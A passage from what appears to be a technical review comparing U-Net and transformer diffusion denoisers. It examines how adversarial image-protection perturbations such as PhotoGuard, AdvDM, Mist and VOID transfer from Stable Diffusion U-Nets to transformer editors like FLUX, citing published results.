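The same algebra implies that a perturbation lying entirely in the discarded directions does not change the network's output. A transformer that predicts the clean image therefore removes the perturbation, while one with the same first layer that predicts the noise leaves all of it in the clean estimate. Kang and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

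### What belongs to the U-Net

In a U-Net, the middle layers have the lowest resolution. A plain transformer keeps the same resolution throughout, and the features that describe what an image shows are outside the middle layers. *U-REPA* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) located these features with a training aid that pulls the features of one chosen layer towards those of a pretrained image-recognition network. This works best at an early layer in ordinary diffusion transformers, but at a middle layer when skip connections are added without changing the resolution. Skip connections alone therefore seem to shift abstract content towards the middle of a network.

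A transformer denoiser can also separate image from noise without a low-resolution middle block. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-Space Diffusion* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a layer's features change when only the noise changes (N) and when only the image changes (S). At high noise levels, the noise share N/(N + S) in the smaller JiT model fell gradually with depth, to 0.22 in the last block.

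A transformer can adapt to each image because its attention weights depend on its input. But it has no separate coarse and fine streams, so one can't gate the other as Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose for U-Nets. AtkPDM's loss on the U-Net's middle block avoids the fine-scale gradients that arrive through skip connections. Attackers have no such convenient target in a plain transformer, because the gradient from any layer returns to the input by the same route.

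### Downsampling and skip connections tested separately

Tian and colleagues added parts of the U-Net to DiT-XL/2, a latent transformer for 256×256 ImageNet images, to find out which part speeds up training. They adjusted the depth to keep the computation similar and trained each version for 400,000 steps.

| Network | Computation (GFLOPs) | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 118.6 | 20.05 |
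| With skip connections | 114.1 | 19.86 |
| With skip connections and downsampling | 108.8 | 13.78 |

They attribute the U-Net's fast training mainly to downsampling, but they did not test downsampling without skip connections. A second experiment shows why this omission matters.

Ning and colleagues built EiT, a pixel-space transformer that keeps all 256 tokens but narrows each from 768 channels to 192 in the middle of the network, then widens it again. Long skip connections link matching layers on either side of the narrow middle. The table gives the distances for the base-size models on ImageNet.

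| Network | Without long skips | With long skips |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-B (constant width) | 3.59 | 3.63 |
| EiT-B (narrow middle) | 3.50 | 3.10 |

Long skips clearly help the narrow network but not the constant-width one. Ning and colleagues explain that the skips carry fine detail around the bottleneck, which would otherwise discard it.

How much each part contributes to the improvement from 3.59 to 3.10 therefore depends on which is added first. If the skips come first, they make the score slightly worse and the narrowing then improves it by 0.53, whereas if the narrowing comes first, it improves the score by only 0.09 and the skips add 0.40. Tian and colleagues added skips first, so their experiment may understate the value of skips in the same way. The comparison with JiT-B is also flawed, because EiT-B uses the computation it saves to run 24 blocks instead of 12.

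With the depth fixed at 24 blocks, larger models still improved with a bottleneck, whether it reduced the spatial resolution or the number of channels. JiT-L scored 2.41 (lower is better), compared with 2.23 for a U-shaped transformer that merges neighbouring tokens and 2.11 for EiT-L, which narrows the channels. These gaps are small, but they don't suggest that a coarse grid is essential to image quality.

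Long skips might also help by giving gradients a shorter path back during training. Lei and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer pixel-space transformer by letting features pass through the skips but blocking the gradients. The distance improved slightly, from 52.1 to 50.1. Replacing the paired skips with direct links from the embedded input to the later layers lowered it to 47.8, and adding their gate lowered it to 36.2. In this network, the skips evidently help by carrying information from the input.

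Further tests by Lei and colleagues partly address whether the gate helps only because it adds parameters. A simpler gate, which multiplied the two sets of features without first passing them through learned matrices, scored 57.1, worse than no gate, so multiplication alone is not enough. Testing a block with the extra matrices but no multiplication would settle the matter, but they do not report such a test. Direct links from the input could restore a short route for an attacker's fine perturbations, with the gate controlling how much passes.

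### From U-Net models to transformer models

The most useful transfer data come from Kim and colleagues, who computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, and tested them on three newer diffusion models. They also computed perturbations directly on each of the newer models. The attacks target the image encoder, the denoiser or both, depending on the method. Each cell in the table gives the Fréchet inception distance first for the transferred perturbation and then for the direct one. All values were measured after cleaning with the method that weakened the protection most, at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

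| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (transformer) | FLUX.1-dev (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 134 / 145 | 113 / 122 | 73 / 80 |
| AdvDM | 151 / 141 | 98 / 116 | 72 / 83 |
| Mist | 147 / 143 | 120 / 119 | 64 / 84 |
| Xue and colleagues' shortened gradient | 143 / 136 | 102 / 119 | 59 / 82 |
| BlurGuard | 153 / 154 | 118 / 125 | 74 / 85 |

PhotoGuard, which attacks only the image encoder, loses 7 to 10 per cent on every target, whether U-Net or transformer. AdvDM and the shortened gradient, which both use the noise prediction, lose nothing on the other U-Net but 14 to 28 per cent on the transformers. This is what one would expect if part of their effect depends on the U-Net. The structural similarity between edits of clean and protected pictures (lower means more disruption) fits this explanation on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It was 0.48 for PhotoGuard,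 transferred or direct, whereas AdvDM's rose from 0.48 to 0.71 when transferred. Two results do not fit. Mist also uses the noise prediction but transferred fully to Stable Diffusion 3.5, and BlurGuard attacks only the encoder but lost more on the transformers (6 and 13 per cent) than on the other U-Net (1 per cent).

The evidence is still thin. The test set has only 80 pictures, and the table includes no score for random noise, so part of each distance may come from the cleaning. If cleaning alone produced a distance of 50 on FLUX.1-dev, AdvDM would keep 65 per cent of its effect after transfer, compared with 86 per cent when calculated from the raw numbers.

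Qiu and colleagues do include random noise, and their results show a much steeper drop. They computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a limit of 8/255 and tested them on two transformer editors. The first column gives results for image-to-image editing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. Smooth and ACE are earlier protections.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | FLUX.2 Klein |
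|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | not reported | 7.6 | 11.1 |
| ACE | 24.8 | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Smooth | 121.3 | 27.6 | 19.9 |
| VOID | 299.2 | 105.3 | 86.6 |

On FLUX.2 Klein, ACE does no better than random noise. VOID, Qiu and colleagues' own method, keeps about a third of its original distance on the two transformers but all of it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a distance of 301). One part of VOID's loss raises the variance that the image encoder outputs, and the other weakens the prompt's influence on the noise prediction. On U-Net models, the encoder part alone produced an average distance of 366, compared with 350 for both parts together, so it accounts for nearly all of the damage there. Qiu and colleagues did not test the two parts separately on FLUX.

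Two smaller tests also found some transfer to Stable Diffusion 3. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were generally less effective on Stable Diffusion 3 than on U-Nets. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), perturbations that target the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 visibly degraded faces and artworks in Stable Diffusion 3, a result the paper describes as preliminary.

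### Encoder or denoiser?

None of these tests changes the denoiser alone. The older Stable Diffusion models have similar image encoders, and version 2.0's encoder was fine-tuned from version 1.5's, according to *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024). Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have newer encoders with 16 latent channels instead of four. If a perturbation is less effective on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cause may therefore be the new encoder, the new denoiser or both.

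The SRIM experiments by Guo and colleagues isolate the encoder route, but only among the three FLUX.2 transformers that share an encoder. With photographs shrunk eightfold, the LPIPS distance between edits of the clean and protected versions fell from 0.466 for the smallest editor to 0.450 for the middle one and 0.386 for the largest. Denoiser size may explain the decline, but the largest editor also used stronger guidance and 28 sampling steps instead of four.

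*DeContext as Defense* (2025) argues that attacks on the encoder ignore how information from the source picture travels through a transformer editor's attention layers to the output. SRIM's results show that an attack can succeed without modelling that path, but they don't show that leaving it out is the best approach. Attacking the encoder also takes less compute. Guo and colleagues left out attacks on the denoiser partly because each step would require backpropagating through a transformer with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

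No published study appears to report the reverse test, with perturbations computed on a transformer model and applied to a U-Net model. SDXL, a U-Net model, and PixArt-Σ, a transformer model, would suit this test because *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that their image encoders are similar. In that study of watermark forgery, attacks tended to transfer better between models with similar encoders, but encoder similarity did not fully explain the transfer. An experimenter could compute two perturbations on each model, one from the encoder alone and one from the denoiser's features, then test all four on both models. If the encoder-based perturbations worked equally well in both directions and the feature-based ones did not, the difference would measure how much of an attack is specific to the denoiser.
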